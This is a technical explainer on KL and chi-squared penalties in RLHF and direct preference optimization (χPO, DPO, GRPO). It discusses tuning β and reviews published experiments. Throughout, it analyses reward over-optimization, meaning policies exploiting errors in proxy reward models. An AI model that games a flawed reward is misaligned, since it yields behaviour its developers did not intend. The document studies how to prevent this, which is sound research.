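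The other option is to add up a chi-squared penalty for each token. Token ratios vary much less, and Zhang and Ba extend their top-k estimator to any f-divergence, though they leave testing it beyond KL to future work. But the sum no longer limits the ratio for the whole response. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the response becomes about 21,000 times as likely. The weight for the whole response is then also about 21,000, but the token-level weights, u − 1 at each token, add up to only 10. If the same increase came from a single token, the token-level total would be about 21,000 too. The token-level version therefore penalizes an increase in one token much more than the same increase spread over many. Reverse KL uses the log ratio, which is 9.95 in both cases.

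## Do the alternatives beat a well-tuned reverse KL baseline?

A new penalty can beat reverse KL in an experiment only because the reverse KL baseline was badly tuned. A fair test would give each method the same number of tries to tune β, the learning rate and the length of training. It would repeat every run with several random seeds and use a final judge that is independent of both the proxy reward and the score used to choose the settings. It would also plot the true reward against the distance from the reference model. If two penalties produce the same curve, any difference in their final rewards comes from how far each run ended from the reference model.

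The plot should show the whole curve. In the earlier three-answer example, the best reverse KL policy is 0.2 nats from the reference and has a true reward of 0.47. The chi-squared policy at that distance has a true reward of 0.62, but the best chi-squared policy is 1.0 nats away and has a true reward of 0.89.

Noise can also account for small differences in win rate. Each method needs about 5,000 judgments to bring the standard error of the difference between two win rates down to 1 point, and many published comparisons use a few hundred. Trying more settings also inflates the best score. If four settings are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average.

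### Equal β is not equal strength

Many studies give every method the same β instead of tuning it. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025), for example, used β = 0.01 for every baseline that has a β, including DPO and SimPO. But SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens while DPO sums them, so for 200-token answers, the same change in token probabilities produces a margin 200 times smaller under SimPO.

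χPO's link function is u + log u. At u = 1 its slope is 2, compared with 1 for DPO's logarithm, so near the reference χPO restrains the policy twice as much at the same β. The difference grows as responses become more likely. Suppose the rejected response stays at its reference probability and the model has to reach 90% confidence in the label. The log-probability of the preferred response must then rise by these amounts:

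| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44 nats | 3.7 nats |
| 0.005 | 439 nats | 6.1 nats |

Cutting β to a tenth multiplies the required rise in the chosen response's log-probability by ten under DPO, but by less than two under χPO. The two methods behave much more similarly when the margin comes from lowering the rejected response's probability, because the logarithm then dominates both link functions.

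In GRPO, the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward varies by prompt, even with a fixed β. Yao and colleagues show that with right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximize 2 arcsin √p, where p is the share of answers that pass. The derivative of this objective with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when half the answers pass and about 10 when 1% do. A KL penalty in the loss doesn't grow in the same way, so relative to the reward it is about five times weaker on the harder prompt.

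### χPO and DPO on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues tested χPO against DPO by training Pythia 1B, a small model from 2023, on about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with the dataset's own on 512 prompts. The table gives win rates, with standard errors over three seeds, and the link function χPO used in each row.

| β | Passes | χPO link | χPO | DPO |
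|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | u^¼ + log u | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | u + log u | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | u^¼ + 0.1 log u | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | u^¼ + 0.1 log u | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | u^¼ + 0.1 log u | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | u^¼ + 0.1 log u | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO and DPO perform about equally well at their best settings. χPO leads by 0.7 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.5. χPO does clearly better at every other setting. At β = 0.005, DPO's summaries become very poor, while χPO's still win about half the time.

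The test favors χPO in one respect, because Huang and colleagues tuned it over four combinations of the power of u and the weight on log u, while DPO had no extra settings to tune. If they chose the combination using the same win rates, the search alone could explain a lead of one or two points, but not gaps of 10 or 36 points. Only one row uses χPO's standard link, u + log u. The others use a weaker penalty, which was easier to optimize.

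The comparison also left out settings that would have suited DPO. The table reports only the end of each run, but in the two-pass runs DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, so stopping early might have raised its best score. Huang and colleagues tested no β above 0.05, though a larger β is the obvious remedy for a method that drifts too far. (They describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in the table differ by a factor of ten.) At equal β, χPO stayed much closer to the reference than DPO did. Without DPO runs at that shorter distance, the experiment can't show whether χPO finds better policies at a given distance or just stays closer to the reference.

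It is also unclear which failure χPO prevented. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* argues that the decline in DPO is mostly overfitting to the training pairs, a different problem from exploiting a reward model. Four passes over the same pairs would encourage overfitting even if the data covered the right responses.

### Why chi-squared should tolerate a small β

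The tolerance is what the theory predicts. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the estimated difference between two rewards, over pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error when the first response comes from the tuned policy instead is at most ε√(1 + 2D), where D is the chi-squared divergence. Subtracting the penalty βD leaves

ε√(1 + 2D) − βD ≤ ε²/(2β) + β/2

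The amount the policy can gain from reward errors is limited, however far it moves. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.05 at β = 0.05 and 0.25 at β = 0.005, so setting β ten times too low makes the limit five times higher.

Reverse KL protects much less against reward model errors than chi-squared does. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model overrates that answer by 1 point and makes no other mistakes. The reward model's overall error, ε, is still below 0.05. At β = 0.05, the penalty for always giving that answer is 0.35 under reverse KL and about 25 under chi-squared.

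Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far χPO's policy can fall short of a chosen competitor. One term in it grows with β and another shrinks as β grows. The best β depends on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match, and developers don't know how good that coverage is.

### Chi-squared and KL with a learned reward

The language-model experiment in *Correlated Proxies* comes closer to a fair test because Laidlaw and colleagues tried nine coefficients for each penalty, with five seeds each. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO. The proxy was a reward model with only 70 million parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered that to 9.16. The table gives median true rewards with standard deviations.

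| Coefficient | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 ± 0.68 | 8.80 ± 2.24 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 ± 0.10 | 16.25 ± 0.13 |

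The best scores are again close, at 16.94 and 16.81, and the difference is smaller than the spread across KL's seeds. But chi-squared improved on the starting policy at five coefficients spanning a factor of 100, while KL did so at only two, about a factor of 3 apart.

GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, compared the answers from the best coefficient of each penalty with the starting policy's. Chi-squared's win rates ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% across the seeds, with a median of 52.8%. KL's median was 51.5%, but one of its seeds won only 11.9% of the time. Yet the five KL runs had a median true reward of 16.81 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so none could have scored below about 16.1. If these are the same runs, the large reward model rated the failed policy almost as highly as the starting one. A reward model that serves as the truth can miss failures, which is a good reason to use an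 unrelated judge as well.

The KL baseline in this experiment is also not reverse KL in its effect. Laidlaw and colleagues added both penalties to the loss, with these terms for each sampled response:

Chi-squared: u + 1/u − 2

KL: log u + 1/u − 1

The KL term is the k3 estimator, which gives the gradient of forward KL when used in the loss. By the same rule, the chi-squared term has the effective link u − 1/u, which corresponds to chi-squared plus forward KL. The experiment therefore compares forward KL with and without an added chi-squared penalty, though only approximately, because PPO reuses its samples for several updates. The result still supports adding chi-squared, but a properly implemented reverse KL penalty might have done better or worse than the forward KL baseline.

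The two link functions also show why a shared coefficient would have been unfair. With the same coefficient, the chi-squared penalty is u + 1 times as strong as the KL penalty at any density ratio u. At their best coefficients, 0.0008 for chi-squared and 0.025 for KL, the two penalties are equally strong when a response has become about 30 times as likely as under the reference model. The KL penalty is stronger below that ratio and weaker above it.

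Chi-squared did not have a wider range of safe coefficients than KL in every one of Laidlaw and colleagues' other tasks. In the glucose task, when the penalty compared states and actions, each divergence beat the reference policy over a fivefold range of coefficients. In the pandemic task, KL beat the reference policy at every coefficient from 0.012 to 1.2.

### What other groups found

Later tests of χPO, which also used the same β for χPO and DPO, mostly repeat the pattern of the summary experiment. In Pipano and colleagues' runs, χPO was about level with DPO after one pass but held up much better after four. In Kim and colleagues' retest, the difference between the two was within the noise.

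Kim and colleagues tried four values of α for f-DPO's α-divergence and reported the one with the best win rate. Even with this advantage over DPO, it did no better on the dialogues.

Barla and colleagues found a case where χPO fails, using a single prompt with three possible answers. χPO outperformed DPO when the reference policy had also produced the preference data, but both methods failed when a different policy had produced it. χPO treats its estimate for an answer as less certain the rarer that answer is under the reference. It therefore gave too much weight to its estimate for a mediocre answer that was common under the reference but that the data contained little information about, and too little weight to an accurate high estimate for the best answer, which was rare under the reference.

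Huang and colleagues' own experiment had the same mismatch. Its summary comparisons date from 2020, so Pythia, released in 2023, can't have written the summaries. χPO still tolerated bad settings in that experiment.

Broader comparisons of DPO variants have found no consistent winner either. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* trained variants from four Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models. On the two instruction-tuned models, DPO was among the strongest at following explicit instructions and on a broad knowledge test, while IPO and CPO did well on math and hard science questions. These benchmarks measure general ability, so they could miss a model that had learned to exploit errors in the preference data. Huang and colleagues note that χPO doesn't seem to belong to the general family of DPO losses that Tang and colleagues proposed in 2024, so tests of that family wouldn't show whether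 χPO is better.

### Recipes with no penalty

Many developers who train reasoning models leave out the KL penalty. DAPO, the GRPO variant used as a baseline in the DPH-RL experiments, is a well-known method without one. If training works best without a penalty, the choice of divergence might seem irrelevant.

However, these recipes usually rely on a checker, which makes far fewer exploitable errors than a learned reward model. If the reward is exactly right, the policy with the highest reward is also the best one, so a penalty can only lower the highest score training can reach. The penalty can still help by keeping training stable or by preserving skills that the checker doesn't test.

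Even with a checker, the evidence is mixed. In Yao and colleagues' math experiments, adding a penalty to GRPO's loss helped the 4-billion-parameter model and hurt the 30-billion-parameter one. With a learned reward, leaving out the penalty can do serious damage, as the drop from 16.37 to 9.16 in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment shows. The success of DAPO and similar recipes is therefore evidence that their checkers are hard to exploit, but it offers little guidance on training against a learned reward.

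### Is tolerance of bad settings worth having?

Finding the best β requires measuring the true reward. Researchers can do this with a large reward model or a paid judge, but developers usually have only the proxy reward. Barla and colleagues' runs showed that the loss on held-out preference data is a poor substitute for the true reward.

Standard defaults help only in settings similar to those already tested. A β of 0.05 and one pass through the data worked well for DPO on the Reddit summaries, but when Raychev and colleagues ran an online version of DPO that collected new comparisons, the best β they tried was 0.002. A developer with a new dataset or reward model doesn't know whether the default or a much smaller β will work better.

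Comparing the widths of the methods' safe β ranges is also fairer than comparing the methods at equal β, because multiplying one method's β by a constant moves its range without changing the ratio between the largest and smallest safe values. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, chi-squared had a hundredfold safe range, compared with threefold for reverse KL.

Setting β too high with reverse KL avoids collapse but loses the whole benefit of tuning. In the same experiment, the two largest KL coefficients left the true reward at 16.33 and 16.25, just below where it started. The benefit lost was only about half a point on that scale. Chi-squared keeps some of it without a precise choice of β.

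χPO's tolerance has limits of its own. At β = 0.005 its win rate was 4 to 6 points below its best, so a bad setting still costs something. The power of u and the weight on log u are two more settings to choose, and choosing them by win rate requires the same true reward that developers lack. But one combination worked at β = 0.005 for one, two and four passes, so at least the length of training needed no tuning there.
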